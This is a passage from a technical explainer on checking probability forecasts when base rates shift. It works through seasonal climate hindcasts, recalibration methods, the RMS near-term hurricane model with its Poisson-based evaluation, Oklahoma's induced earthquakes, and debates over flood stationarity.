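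With the original periods, the physical models beat the regression at forecasting the onset of El Niño, where they might be expected to do best because persistence is no help. The advantage disappeared when Risbey and colleagues swapped the training and test periods. For La Niña, the models did better only after the swap. Their warm drift in the later period had helped them forecast warm events, and their cold drift in the earlier period had helped with cold events. Each period contained only about half a dozen El Niño onsets, too few to separate skill from a bias that happened to help.

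Developers can still use the unfair correction to estimate how good the forecasts would be without the changing bias, but it is the wrong guide for someone deciding whether to rely on them. Risbey and colleagues point out that much of the estimated value of seasonal forecasts to Australian agriculture was calculated from unfair hindcasts, so farmers are likely to get less skill than they expect.

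Simple methods have remained competitive. Entropic learning is a family of statistical methods that need little computing power. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) compares one of them with the collection of El Niño forecasts published by Columbia University's International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI). Over 2012–2022, the statistical method had higher ranked probability skill than IRI's collection from nine months ahead, and it beat climatology out to 22 months. However, IRI published its forecasts in real time, while the developers of the new method could see how those years had turned out.

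### Skill that changes between decades

Even a fair hindcast measures skill only in the years it covers. Weisheimer, Befort and colleagues (2020), in *Seasonal Forecasts of the Twentieth Century*, extended the test to 110 years by running an ECMWF model from four start dates a year between 1901 and 2010. They then correlated the winter forecasts with actual outcomes over moving 30-year windows.

El Niño forecasts were very skillful in recent decades and about as skillful at the start of the 20th century, but less so in between. For the Southern Oscillation index, which measures the pressure difference across the tropical Pacific, the correlation between forecasts and observations fell below about 0.8 from the 1930s to the 1960s. Forecasts of large-scale winter weather patterns over the North Atlantic and North America were also worse in mid-century than before or after.

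Sparse observations may not be the explanation, since they were even sparser in the early 1900s, when skill was high. Weisheimer and colleagues suspect a change in the climate system. However, they used the same reconstruction of past weather to start the forecasts and to check them. Where observations are few, such a reconstruction depends more on the model that produced it, which could make the early forecasts look better than they were.

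A hindcast for 1981–2010 therefore covers a period when El Niño was relatively easy to predict. A forecaster who uses that record to decide how strong a probability to issue would be overconfident if conditions like those of the 1940s returned.

Verifiers can estimate part of this uncertainty by resampling whole years. *LatENSO v1.0* (2026), which describes a machine-learning system for El Niño forecasts, uses overlapping 24-month forecasts from 36 starting years. Its developers drew 36 years at random, with replacement, keeping all forecasts from each chosen year together, and repeated this 10,000 times to obtain confidence intervals. Because an El Niño can run past the end of a calendar year, they also tried blocks of two to four years. They fixed their criteria for four main comparisons in advance so that they could not choose a favourable test after seeing the scores. However, resampling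 cannot represent kinds of decades that are missing from the record.

### Calibration by period

Changes between decades can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance every time, and the event happens 20% of the time in the first half of a record and 40% in the second. Over the whole record the frequency is 30%, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated.

| Period | Stated | Observed | Calibration error | Brier score |
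|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 30% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Second half | 30% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Whole record | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 |

The two errors have opposite signs and cancel, so a reliability diagram for the whole record would not reveal that the risk in the second half was a third higher than forecast.

The remedy is to split the record by period and compare the average stated probability with the observed frequency in each. Small samples limit how finely a verifier can split the record. With 25 independent forecasts in each half, the standard error of each frequency is about nine percentage points, nearly as large as the ten-point error. A verifier needs about 40 independent forecasts in each half to show, at the usual 95% level, that the two frequencies differ. Verifiers can pool places to get more cases, but neighbouring places usually share the same warm season, so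 their cases are not fully independent.

A change of forecasting system is another reason to split the verification record. IRI's *Seasonal Climate Verifications* covers real-time forecasts issued since late 1997, but IRI changed its system in 2017, so a score averaged over the whole period combines results from different systems. IRI publishes separate hindcast scores for the system it was using as of May 2023.

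IRI's early seasonal outlooks had a calibration error that went in the same direction for years. *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, by Barnston, Li and colleagues, covers outlooks from late 1997 to 2008. For the tropics half a month ahead, forecasters gave above-normal temperatures an average chance of 43%, but they occurred 68% of the time. Below-normal temperatures were given a 23% chance and occurred 10% of the time.

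The forecasts nevertheless had a ranked probability skill of 0.17, because the reference, which gave each category a one-third chance, was even further off. For the above-normal category alone, the forecasts' Brier score was 0.273, against 0.341 for the reference. A constant forecast of 68%, the 11-year frequency of above-normal seasons, would have scored 0.218, better than either. Nobody knew that frequency in 1997, but about two-thirds of seasons were already above normal in 1998–2000. IRI's forecasters raised their probabilities after an early evaluation found the cold bias, but not by nearly enough.

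Barnston and colleagues also used a measure that ignores calibration: how often the forecasts correctly ranked two seasons that ended in different categories. Guessing would score 50%. The temperature forecasts scored 62% in the tropics and 52% elsewhere. Outside the tropics, then, most of the apparent skill came from favoring the warm category, and the forecasters could hardly tell warmer years from cooler ones.

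Their reliability diagram for warm seasons in the tropics follows this line closely:

observed frequency = 0.256 + 0.974 × stated probability

The slope is almost 1, so warm seasons were about ten points more common when the forecast probability was ten points higher. The error was a nearly constant 25 points, and the square of this error accounts for 0.0600 of the total calibration error of 0.0605.

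A rating that uses only the slope would miss such an error. Weisheimer and Palmer (2013), in *On the Reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, rated hindcasts for 21 land regions from ECMWF's System 4, which the centre has since replaced. They fitted a line to each reliability diagram and resampled the data 1,000 times to find a range for its slope.

| Rating | Range of the slope | Example |
|---|---|---|
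| 5, perfect | Includes 1 and stays where forecasts beat climatology | Warm winters in the Sahel |
| 4, very useful after calibration | Stays where forecasts beat climatology but excludes 1 | Wet summers in East Africa |
| 3, marginally useful | Positive, but reaches the area without skill | Dry winters in West Africa |
| 2, not useful | Cannot be told apart from 0 | Dry summers in southern Europe |
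| 1, "dangerously useless" | Negative | Dry summers in northern Europe |

The most common rating was 4 for temperature and 3 for rainfall. These ratings are now mainly of historical interest, and they were probably generous. Weisheimer and Palmer measured every season against the 1981–2010 average, leaving out only the year being forecast. This cross-validated correction, which Risbey and colleagues later classed as unfair, removes the average bias before the test begins.

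More recent models can be wrong in the opposite direction from IRI's early forecasts. Collins found that above-normal seasons made up more than half of all seasons across North America in the last ten years of 1991–2020, and that the models predicted them even more often than they occurred. IRI's record covers different models and a larger area, so comparing the two results does not show when the error changed direction. Before correcting a forecast, a verifier needs to know whether the most recent forecasts predicted above-normal seasons too often or too rarely.

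### Shifting the odds

The simplest repair changes only the base rate and leaves alone what the forecaster knows about the particular case. It works with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing some evidence:

odds = L × b/(1 − b)

Here b is the base rate, and L is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears before events divided by how often it appears otherwise. If the base rate changes to b′ and L stays the same, the new odds are L × b′/(1 − b′). Dividing one equation by the other removes L:

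new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance, assuming a base rate of 5%, but the base rate is now 15%. The forecast odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. The base-rate odds have risen from 0.053 to 0.176, a factor of 3.35. Multiplying the forecast odds by this factor gives new odds of 0.373, or a probability of 27%.

Tripling the probability would have given 30% here, but it would turn a 40% forecast into 120%. Correcting the odds instead turns 40% into 69%. This correction adds the same constant to the log odds of every forecast, so statisticians call it an intercept shift.

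This correction works well for the town's second forecaster, who could tell warmer Julys from cooler ones but used the old base rate. Raising that rate from 33% to 53% changes the stated probabilities of 43% and 23% to 63% and 40%, close to the true frequencies of 63% and 43%. A small error remains because warming shifts the temperature by a constant amount, which is not quite the same as multiplying the odds by a constant.

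The old base rate in the formula has to be the one the forecaster used. IRI's official categories implied one-third, but its forecasters had already allowed for some warming. Correcting from one-third to 68% would count part of that warming twice and turn their average forecast of 43% into 76%. Correcting from 43% to 68% gives the right average.

The formula also assumes that the likelihood ratio of the evidence has not changed. Suppose a warning sign used to appear before 38% of events and 18% of non-events, for a likelihood ratio of 2.1. At a base rate of 5%, that gives the 10% forecast above. Now suppose that warming has made the sign more common, so that it appears before 60% of events and 45% of non-events. The ratio has fallen to 1.33, and at a base rate of 15% the right forecast is 19%, but the odds correction would give 27% because it still uses the old ratio.

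A different failure occurs when the base rate has risen only because the evidence has become more common. Suppose floods happen in 40% of El Niño winters and 10% of others. If El Niño winters go from a quarter of all winters to half, the overall flood rate rises from 17.5% to 25%. The chance of a flood in an El Niño winter is still 40%, so a forecaster who knows that El Niño is coming should keep the forecast at 40%, but the odds correction would raise it to 51%.

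Before using the correction, a forecaster should ask why the base rate rose and, if possible, check whether the warning sign still appears before the same shares of events and non-events. For rare events there may be too few recent cases to check, and the assumption that these shares have not changed then rests on a physical argument.

### Refitting, adding the trend and updating

Where recent outcomes are available, a forecaster can estimate the correction from them. A common formula is

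log(new odds) = c + s × log(old odds)

The intercept c raises or lowers every forecast. A slope s below 1 pulls forecasts towards even odds, which reduces overconfidence, and a slope above 1 pushes them away. Refitting c and s every year on a rolling window lets a forecaster follow a drifting bias, but with the same trade-off between lag and noise as in estimating a base rate. With 15 independent seasons at a single place and probabilities near 50%, the standard error of c alone is about 0.52, enough to move a 50% forecast to 37% or 63%. Weisheimer and Palmer warned that even 30 years is not a large sample for this purpose.

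Trend-aware post-processing reduces the lag by estimating the trend separately. In a simplified version, with f for the model's forecast and the two trend lines evaluated for the target year,

corrected forecast = observed trend + k × (f − model's trend)

The forecaster removes the model's own trend, keeps a fraction k of what remains, and adds it to the observed trend. If the model has no skill, k is close to zero and the forecast falls back to a climatology that warms with time.

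*Post-processing Sub-seasonal to Seasonal Climate Forecasts Under Climate Change* (Shao, 2022) built a fuller version by adding a trend to an existing statistical calibration method. At three Australian stations, the corrected SEAS5 forecasts of January maximum temperatures were more skilful and more reliable than both the raw forecasts and those calibrated without a trend. But this version estimated the trend only from the hindcast years, which are so few that the estimate may be largely due to chance. Shao therefore allowed for uncertainty in the trend before extending the method to the whole continent. Adding the trend improved accuracy mainly in regions where the observed trend was significant or where the forecasts calibrated without it had a trend in the wrong direction.

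Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing long‐term trends into subseasonal temperature forecasts through trend‐aware postprocessing*, used a 30-year observed trend to correct forecasts for the weeks ahead, because these had only 20 years of hindcasts. In the first week, when the raw forecasts were skilful, the corrected forecasts mostly kept the 20-year trend. By the fourth week, when the raw forecasts had little skill, the corrected ones reverted to the 30-year trend. In both weeks, the corrected forecasts were more reliable than the raw ones and at least as skilful.

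Online updating adjusts the correction after every outcome instead of waiting for a yearly refit. The simplest rule changes only the intercept:

new c = c + η(o − p)

As in the Brier score, p is the stated probability and o the outcome, while η sets the size of the step. With η at 0.2, a 30% forecast rises to 33% after an event and falls to 29% after a non-event. If the true frequency jumps from 20% to 40%, the forecasts take about 18 outcomes to get halfway there. A larger step would make the forecasts adapt faster but also vary more. Even at 0.2, if the event always has a 30% chance, the stated probability would typically vary between 24% and 37%. Seasonal forecasters also wait months for each outcome.

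Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, tested a more elaborate system on U.S. forecasts two to six weeks ahead. For each date, it chose its correction settings, such as how many days around the target date to average, by comparing their errors over the previous three years. Every step used only data available when the forecast was issued. Over 2018–2021, the system cut the average temperature bias of the U.S. government's CFSv2 model from −1.2°C to −0.18°C. For rainfall three to four weeks ahead, the adaptive correction gave ECMWF's forecasts an average skill of 0.21, compared with 0.15 for ECMWF's standard correction.

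The gains for temperature were larger, at 60–90% over the raw ECMWF forecasts, but harder to interpret. Mouatadid and colleagues measured skill as a correlation with departures from the 1981–2010 average, without first subtracting the mean departure. Learning how much warmer recent years have been therefore raises a method's score. The rainfall result is better evidence that the system does more than adjust for the warming.

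### When recalibration makes forecasts worse

A correction learned from too few cases can add more error than it removes. If the forecasts miss the true frequency q by m on average, and a forecaster estimates the miss from n independent cases, subtracting it changes the expected Brier score by about

q(1 − q)/n − m²

For the forecaster who says 30% when the event happens 40% of the time, the correction needs more than 24 cases to improve the Brier score. It worsens the score by 0.014 with ten cases and improves it by 0.006 with 60.

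This calculation assumes that the frequency stays the same after the training period. If the forecaster had recalibrated on the first half of the record, when the event happened 20% of the time, the forecast would have dropped from 30% to 20% just before the frequency rose to 40%. The calibration error in the second half would have been 0.04 instead of 0.01.

The model's bias can also change abruptly. New satellite data entered CFSv2's starting conditions in October 1998 and shifted its average state. DelSole and Tippett corrected a dozen models using each model's average error for 1982–1998, and within a few years of January 1999 all the other models were significantly more accurate than CFSv2. When they started the random walk in 1982, its slope changed visibly around 2000. A forecaster who plotted it in real time could have found the problem without knowing about the new satellite data.

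IRI's forecasters corrected overconfidence in the computer models they started from, but this made their temperature forecasts slightly worse, lowering the ranked probability skill from 0.188 to 0.174. For warm seasons in the tropics, the models had a reliability slope of only 0.51. The forecasters moved the probabilities towards one-third, which brought the slope to 0.97. They also shifted the forecasts slightly towards warmth, but the first adjustment had the larger effect. The average chance of above normal therefore fell from 48% to 43%, when the event was happening more than two-thirds of the time.

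The same treatment raised the skill of their rainfall forecasts, which had little trend, from −0.019 to 0.011. Moving an overconfident forecast towards the base rate helps only if that base rate is roughly right, so the forecasters needed to correct the intercept before the slope or at the same time.

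## Verifying rare hazards whose rate may have changed

A forecaster needs dozens of independent cases to recalibrate a probability, and for a rare hazard those may take a lifetime to accumulate. Between 1900 and 2005, an average of 1.7 hurricanes a year struck the United States. If experts decide that the rate has risen by a quarter, decades may pass before anyone can tell from the count whether they were right, but insurers still have to set this year's premiums.

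### The RMS panel

Catastrophe modellers, which simulate thousands of possible storms and estimate what each would cost an insurer, used to take the frequency of hurricanes from the whole record since about 1900. Twelve hurricanes struck the United States in 2004 and 2005 and cost insurers more than $80 billion. In 2006 the three largest firms, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), AIR Worldwide and EQECAT, introduced "near-term" models that assumed more hurricane damage over the next five years.

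Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood (2007) explain RMS's reasoning in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period*. The Atlantic had been unusually active since 1995, so an average that included the quiet years from 1970 to 1994 no longer represented current activity. RMS chose a five-year horizon because it roughly covers one El Niño cycle, is shorter than past busy and quiet phases, and matches how far ahead insurers plan.

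In October 2005, RMS brought the hurricane scientists James Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Thomas Knutson and Mark Saunders together in Bermuda. They considered hurricanes over the ocean first, then those that reach the coast.

1. All four expected the high activity to last at least another 10 to 15 years. They gave 90% of the weight to the average for 1995–2005 and 10% to the average for 1950–2005. This produced 8.2 Atlantic hurricanes a year, against a long-term 6.2, and 3.9 major ones (winds of at least 111 mph), against 2.7.
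2. Each expert gave probabilities that the rate of US landfalls would exceed certain values, including the 1900–2005 average of 1.7 and the 1995–2005 average of 2.4. RMS converted these into rates and averaged them, which gave 2.1 a year, 0.9 of them major. Major landfalls were therefore 35% above the long-term average and weaker ones 20% above it.
3. As a check, RMS noted that about 27% of major Atlantic hurricanes since 1950 had still been major when they reached the US coast. Taking 27% of 3.9 gives about one a year, close to the panel's 0.9.

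The check depends on the share of major hurricanes that strike the coast, which weakens it. Between 1995 and 2003 that share was only about 10%, which would have given 0.4 major landfalls a year. NOAA's *North Atlantic Hurricane Basin (1851-2025)* (2026) shows the same problem for hurricanes of all strengths. From 1995 to 2003, 14 struck the United States, or 1.6 a year, slightly below the long-term average. The next two seasons, which had prompted the new models, brought 12 more and raised the average since 1995 to 2.4, so they account for the entire increase at the coast.

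The meeting was also less formal than RMS's description of it, according to St. John (2010), in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, a newspaper investigation. Elsner wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested a shift from Florida towards the Carolinas, but the facilitator said there was no time. "We were just winging it," he told the paper. Emanuel had come to doubt any five-year prediction of major hurricanes, while Knutson said he would give the same assessment again. (An RMS spokeswoman told The Royal Gazette that Elsner felt the paper had exaggerated his concerns.)

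A second panel of seven, including three of the original four, met in October 2006, and its results were within 1–2% of the first panel's on most measures. Since the two panels shared members and almost all their data, their agreement adds little support for the results.

RMS's new model raised expected annual hurricane losses by about 40% nationwide. St. John reports that the change left insurers $82 billion short of what they needed, and that they spent years closing the gap by raising premiums and cancelling policies. Florida's review commission must approve such models before insurers can use them to set rates, and it never accepted a near-term model.

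### Five quiet years

No hurricane struck the United States in 2006. *Continental United States Hurricane Impacts/Landfalls 1851-2018* (Landsea, 2019) lists Humberto in 2007; Dolly, Gustav and Ike in 2008; and none in 2009 or 2010. Four hurricanes therefore struck in those five years, none of them major and none in Florida. The panel's rates implied 10 or 11, with four or five major.

The panel forecast the number of Atlantic hurricanes better than the number of U.S. landfalls, and most of its error came from estimating what share of hurricanes would make landfall. The Atlantic produced 34 hurricanes in those five years, or 6.8 a year, which is above the long-term average of 6.2 but well below the forecast of 8.2. Twelve of them formed in 2010, and Klotzbach and Gray (2010), in *Summary of 2010 Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity*, called the United States very fortunate that none of those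 came ashore as a hurricane.

Karen Clark, who had founded AIR Worldwide and by then ran her own consultancy, was the most prominent critic in the industry. Writing for the Society of Actuaries (2009), she compared the three firms' models with the first three seasons. She put insured losses at $13.3 billion, against $30 billion for the long-term average and $42 billion for RMS's model. In her report after the fifth season, she noted that four of the five years had brought minimal insured losses (quoted in Pielke, *Hurricane Damage Risk and Predictions*, 2011). She had also found the models' losses too high in her reports on the first three and first four seasons, according to Bernews' *Re/Insurer Hurricane Model Questioned* (2011).

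Clark estimated the modellers' landfall rates from their increases in losses because she thought they had not published the rates. For RMS, she raised the long-term rate of 1.7 by 40% and got 2.4. But part of the increase in losses came from stronger storms, as she acknowledged, and RMS's own paper gives a rate of 2.1. A test that uses 2.4 is therefore too harsh on the panel.

Roger Pielke, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, tracked the losses and concluded after four seasons, in *Evaluation of RMS Hurricane Damage Forecast 2006-2010* (2009), that the historical average had already been closer than RMS's forecast in at least three of the five years. For RMS to be closer on the five-year total, insured losses in 2010 would have needed to reach at least $23 billion, which had about a 6% chance based on the historical record.

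RMS and its competitors made four replies, and they are of very different quality.

Two quiet years provide very little information, though more than none. Robert Muir-Wood, RMS's chief researcher, only slightly overstated this when he wrote that nobody could draw any conclusion from them (in Pielke 2007, *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation*).

By 2011 RMS was arguing that its critics had misunderstood the product. The company said the rate was the average to expect "over many five-year periods", not a prediction of the count in one of them (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). This is a fair description of a probability forecast, but the forecast can still be scored. A rate of 2.1 implies a probability for every possible count, so a verifier can compare the probability of the actual count under that rate with its probability under a different rate.

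David Smith of EQECAT said the choice of starting year is critical, since losses averaged about $3 billion a year over 2006–2010 but $15 billion over 2004–2010. Starting in 2004 would score the model on the two seasons that inspired it, and hindcasts look too good when known outcomes leak into them this way. The forecasters had named 2006–2010 in advance.

RMS also noted that hurricanes had struck Mexico, the Caribbean and Canada in 2010, according to Canadian Underwriter's *RMS fires back at report criticizing near-term hurricane models* (2011). Those landfalls support the panel's view of ocean conditions but have no bearing on the US landfall rate used to set Florida premiums.

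### The Poisson test

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If λ is the rate per year and T the number of years, the probability of k events is

P(k) = (λT)ᵏ e^(−λT) / k!

To compare two rates, divide one probability by the other. The factorial and the T's cancel, which leaves the likelihood ratio

R = (λ₁/λ₂)ᵏ × e^((λ₂ − λ₁)T)

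R is the probability of the count under λ₁ divided by its probability under λ₂. The base-2 logarithm of R is the difference between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores, so this is the same scoring rule as before, applied to a count.

With λ₁ = 1.7 and λ₂ = 2.4, each year multiplies the ratio by e^0.7, or 2.0, and each hurricane multiplies it by 1.7/2.4, or 0.71.

| Season | US hurricanes | Odds for 1.7 against Clark's 2.4 | Odds for 1.7 against the panel's 2.1 |
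|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2007 | 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 2008 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 2009 | 0 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 2010 | 0 | 8.3 | 3.2 |

After five years, the cumulative odds favor the long-term rate by about 8 to 1 if the forecast was 2.4 hurricanes a year, but only by about 3 to 1 if it was 2.1. The long-term rate of 1.7 also fit poorly, since it gives four or fewer hurricanes in five years a probability of 7.4%. That probability is 2.1% at a rate of 2.1 and 0.8% at 2.4.

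A forecaster who gave the panel's forecast and the long-term average equal probability in 2006 would have given the long-term average a 76% probability by the end of 2010. The blended rate would have fallen only from 1.9 to 1.8, even though the panel's forecast seemed to have missed badly.

How long would a decisive answer take? If λ₁ is the true rate, the logarithm of R grows each year by an average of

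λ₂ − λ₁ − λ₁ ln(λ₂/λ₁)

If the true annual rate is 1.7, the expected log likelihood ratio favouring it over 2.4 grows by 0.114 a year. Odds of 20 to 1 need a total of ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 26 years. If the true rate is 2.4, the same odds in its favour take about 23 years, so 25 is a fair summary. RMS's forecast calls for comparing 1.7 with 2.1, which takes about 70 years.

Even these figures are optimistic, since they assume a Poisson process, in which the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. From 2006 to 2026 the mean was 1.6 and the variance 2.7, because seasons such as 2020, with six US hurricanes, alternated with seasons that had none. A rough correction divides the logarithm of the odds by the ratio of variance to mean, 1.7. This reduces the odds of 8 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1 and lengthens the 25 years to more than 40.

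Pielke (2009), in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages*, reached a similar conclusion and added that when there are many models, one can outperform the historical average by luck. RMS scientists had published 20 models whose forecasts for the following years ranged from 8% below the historical average to 43% above it, so at least one was almost certain to predict more accurately than the average. Pielke compares this to a swindler who tells half of 65,536 people that one football team will win and the other half that it will lose, then repeats this each week with those who received the correct prediction. After eight weeks, 256 people have seen eight correct predictions. By the same logic, luck alone would produce odds of roughly 20 to 1 in favour of the best of 20 models, so a verifier should require odds closer to 400 to 1.

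Pielke sat on RMS's 2008 panel, where the experts ranked 39 models instead of estimating the rate themselves. St. John reports that he later replaced the rankings with random numbers and got nearly the same forecast. RMS's choice of models had therefore largely determined the result.

He advised decision makers to start from the historical record and to label any departure from it as a hedge. That is sensible, but as RMS's scientists argued, failing to detect a change in the landfall record does not show that the rate is constant. If it takes 70 years to confirm a rise from 1.7 to 2.1, it takes about as long to rule one out.

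### The forecast for 2017–2021

RMS moved from expert panels to a weighted average of 13 statistical models. Its forecast for 2017–2021 put landfalls 1% below the long-term rate and major landfalls 6% below. RMS said this was the first time its five-year forecast had fallen below the average. Models that look for shifts between busy and quiet phases had detected a quiet phase since 2011. Models based on sea surface temperature had not, but the shift models had scored better on past periods, so they had more weight. The new forecast lowered modelled average annual losses by 16% from the previous one.

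The next five seasons brought 3, 2, 2, 6 and 2 hurricanes to the US coast. A rate just under 1.7 implies 8.4 in five years, and 15 occurred, which has a probability of about 2.5% or less for any count that high. Six were major, against about three expected. (NOAA's table enters Irma, in 2017, as Category 1 and Landsea's list has it as Category 4, so a verifier who used only the table would count five.)

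This miss provides almost no evidence about the 1% adjustment, because distinguishing a rate from one 1% lower at odds of 20 to 1 would take about 35,000 years. The forecast was in effect the long-term average, which did badly in those five years. The 2017–2021 count is 3.2 times as probable at the panel's old rate of 2.1 as at 1.7, which almost exactly cancels the evidence from 2006–2010.

RMS's *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* shows how much the forecast depended on single storms. The company kept its forecast after the destructive 2017 season but published how different outcomes in 2018 would change the next one. After a quiet year, the forecast rate would stay below average. After one major US landfall, the shift models would no longer show a quiet phase, and the forecast would rise slightly above average. In October 2018, Hurricane Michael struck Florida as a Category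 5. If one landfall can move a five-year rate from below average to above it, the rate is following noise, as rates based on short windows do when they follow a few unusual years.

NOAA's table lists 1, 1, 5 and 0 hurricanes for the 2022 to 2025 seasons. The Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026 (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026) was Isaias, which came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 (WeatherNation, *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up*, 2026). This brings the total since 2006 to 33 in 21 years, or 1.57 a year.

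Over the whole period, the odds are 28 to 1 for 1.7 over 2.4 but only 4 to 1 for 1.7 over 2.1. The odds for 1.7 over 2.1 were 10 to 1 after 2015 but fell to 3 to 1 after 2020, so anyone who had treated the question as settled in 2015 would have had to reopen it five years later.

### Oklahoma's earthquakes

Some hazard rates change so fast that a verifier can see the change within weeks. Before 2009, Oklahoma had one or two earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in a typical year. Oil and gas companies then began injecting far more wastewater deep underground, which raised the pressure on old faults. The state had about 900 such earthquakes in 2015. As oil prices fell and regulators ordered companies to inject less, the count dropped to about 600 in 2016, 300 in 2017 and 200 in 2018.

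The US Geological Survey normally maps earthquake hazard for decades ahead and leaves out induced earthquakes, because their rate depends on companies' decisions. In March 2016 it issued its first one-year forecast that included them, based mainly on the most recent earthquakes. The forecast gave parts of Oklahoma a chance of damaging shaking similar to that in seismically active parts of California.

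Petersen, Mueller and colleagues (2017) checked their first forecast in *2017 One-Year Seismic-Hazard Forecast for the Central and Eastern United States from Induced and Natural Earthquakes*. In the Oklahoma–Kansas area, all 21 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in 2016, including three of magnitude 5 or more, fell inside the zone of highest hazard. North Texas and north Arkansas, which they had also flagged, had no earthquakes above magnitude 2.7. This is not a clear failure, because they flagged places where the chance of damaging shaking exceeded 1% in a year, and most such places should go a year without it.

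The forecasts did well on these tests of location, but the rate was harder to forecast. A forecaster who repeated the previous year's count would have been 50% too high in 2016 and 100% too high in 2017. The USGS method also lagged somewhat because it relied on the latest earthquakes, but annual updates kept the error from growing. The 2017 forecast lowered the rates in the areas of induced activity after the drop in 2016.

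Updating worked here because aftershocks are frequent enough to expose a wrong rate quickly. Under a Poisson model with a true rate of 600 a year and a forecast of 900, the odds against the forecast reach 20 to 1 in about three weeks. Aftershocks cluster, so it actually takes longer, but still only months. Detecting a change of the same proportion in US hurricanes would take decades.

Oklahoma's largest recorded earthquake, magnitude 5.8 near Pawnee, came in September 2016, after the number of small ones had been falling for months. Forecasters can track small earthquakes closely, but to forecast the dangerous ones they have to assume a relation between small and large earthquakes, and three large events in a year are too few to test it.

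### Is stationarity dead?

Engineers who design dams and levees face this problem with rates that change slowly. They fit a curve to a river's largest flow in each past year and use it to estimate, for example, the flow with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. This method assumes stationarity, meaning that the river varies within unchanging limits.

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity Is Dead* that planners should no longer assume stationarity by default, because human-caused warming was altering the averages and extremes of rainfall, evaporation and river flow.

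Lins and Cohn (2011) replied in *Stationarity: Wanted Dead or Alive?* that rivers have long runs of wet and dry years even without lasting change, so a trend in a short record may be part of a natural swing. When nobody understands the long-term behaviour, they preferred a simple model with known flaws to a sophisticated one that may not match reality. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) objected in *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards* that stationarity is a property of a model, and that a modeller needs a reason beyond the trend itself before letting the model's parameters change.

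Nobody on either side disputes that the climate is warming. They disagree about whether an estimated trend in flood records improves predictions, and a verifier can test that. Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, split 1,250 US river records in half. They fitted three models to the first half of each record and scored their predictions for the second half:

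- a stationary model, with one unchanging distribution;
- a nonstationary model, which fits a trend and extends it through the second half;
- an updated stationary model, which fits a trend but then holds the distribution fixed at its value at the end of the first half.

The stationary model did best overall, and extending the trend was rarely the best choice. In rivers where people had altered the catchment during the first half, for example by building a dam or a city, the updated stationary model was strongly preferable to the other two.

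That result supports part of each argument. A trend estimated from a few decades of floods is so uncertain that extending it usually adds more error than it removes, as Lins and Cohn feared. But where a change has a known physical cause, the old distribution is the wrong starting point. The test may also make stationarity look more accurate than it will be for future floods, because it covers only warming that had already happened. A few decades of peak flows on any one river contain hardly any 1% floods, so the scores mostly reflect ordinary high water.

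Diffenbaugh (2020), in *Verification of extreme event attribution*, compared published estimates of how likely record-breaking events had become, based on 1961–2005, with what happened in 2006–2017. Record-breaking hot and wet events occurred considerably more often than the estimates implied. He attributed most of the difference to the additional warming between the two periods. The results for dry events were too uncertain to judge.

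A simple benchmark for such a test assumes that a place's climate has not changed. The highest value in 57 years is then equally likely to occur in any year, so the chance that it occurs in the last 12 is 12/57, or 21%. A verifier can count the places where the 1961–2005 record was broken in 2006–2017 and compare their share with 21%, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Unlike Diffenbaugh's estimates, this benchmark assumes no warming, so a higher share shows only that the rate has changed, not by how much.

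Hot extremes differ from river floods because temperature has a strong trend compared with its year-to-year variation, while floods also depend on how wet the soil was, where the storm stalled and what people have built upstream.

### Pooling places

Luke and Diffenbaugh could test rare events because they combined data from many places. If the chance of a "hundred-year" flood at a river gauge doubled from 1% to 2% a year, it would take about 775 years on average to establish the increase at 20 to 1 with one gauge, but about eight years with 100 independent gauges.

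Neighbouring gauges are not independent, since one storm can flood them all. If the yearly outcomes at n gauges have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 gauges and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five, and the eight years become 160. Adding more gauges in the same region hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. Gauges in other regions do help.

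Pooling also assumes that the rate has changed by a similar proportion everywhere. The places need not share a base rate, but combining places with different ones can make a forecast appear skillful when it is not, as the two islands showed. A verifier can avoid this by giving each place its own baseline and pooling only the proportional change. For floods, this means comparing the total expected across all gauges under their old rates with the total that occurred. If floods have doubled on half the rivers and halved on the others, the pooled ratio will be 1.25, which is wrong for every river.

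Hurricane forecasters can pool data by counting hurricanes across the whole Atlantic. Coughlin et al. (2009), who also wanted five-year landfall predictions, point out that the Atlantic has many more hurricanes than the US coast and so gives more reliable statistics. Distinguishing the panel's rate of 8.2 Atlantic hurricanes a year from the long-term 6.2 takes about 11 years of data, while distinguishing its landfall rate from the long-term landfall rate takes about 70. The Atlantic counts for 2006–2010 only slightly favored the long-term average, with odds of 1.6 to 1.

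The insurer, however, needs the landfall rate, which is only loosely related to the Atlantic-wide hurricane rate. Pielke found that, from 1966 to 2008, the number of Atlantic hurricanes in a season had a correlation of 0.52 with the number that struck the United States. He also imagined a forecaster who knew each season's total number of Atlantic storms in advance and assumed that a constant share would strike the coast as hurricanes. That forecaster would have beaten the historical average in only five of the nine years from 2000. Much of the increase in Atlantic storms had come in the far east of the ocean, a long way from the U.S. coast.

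### Scoring only the disasters

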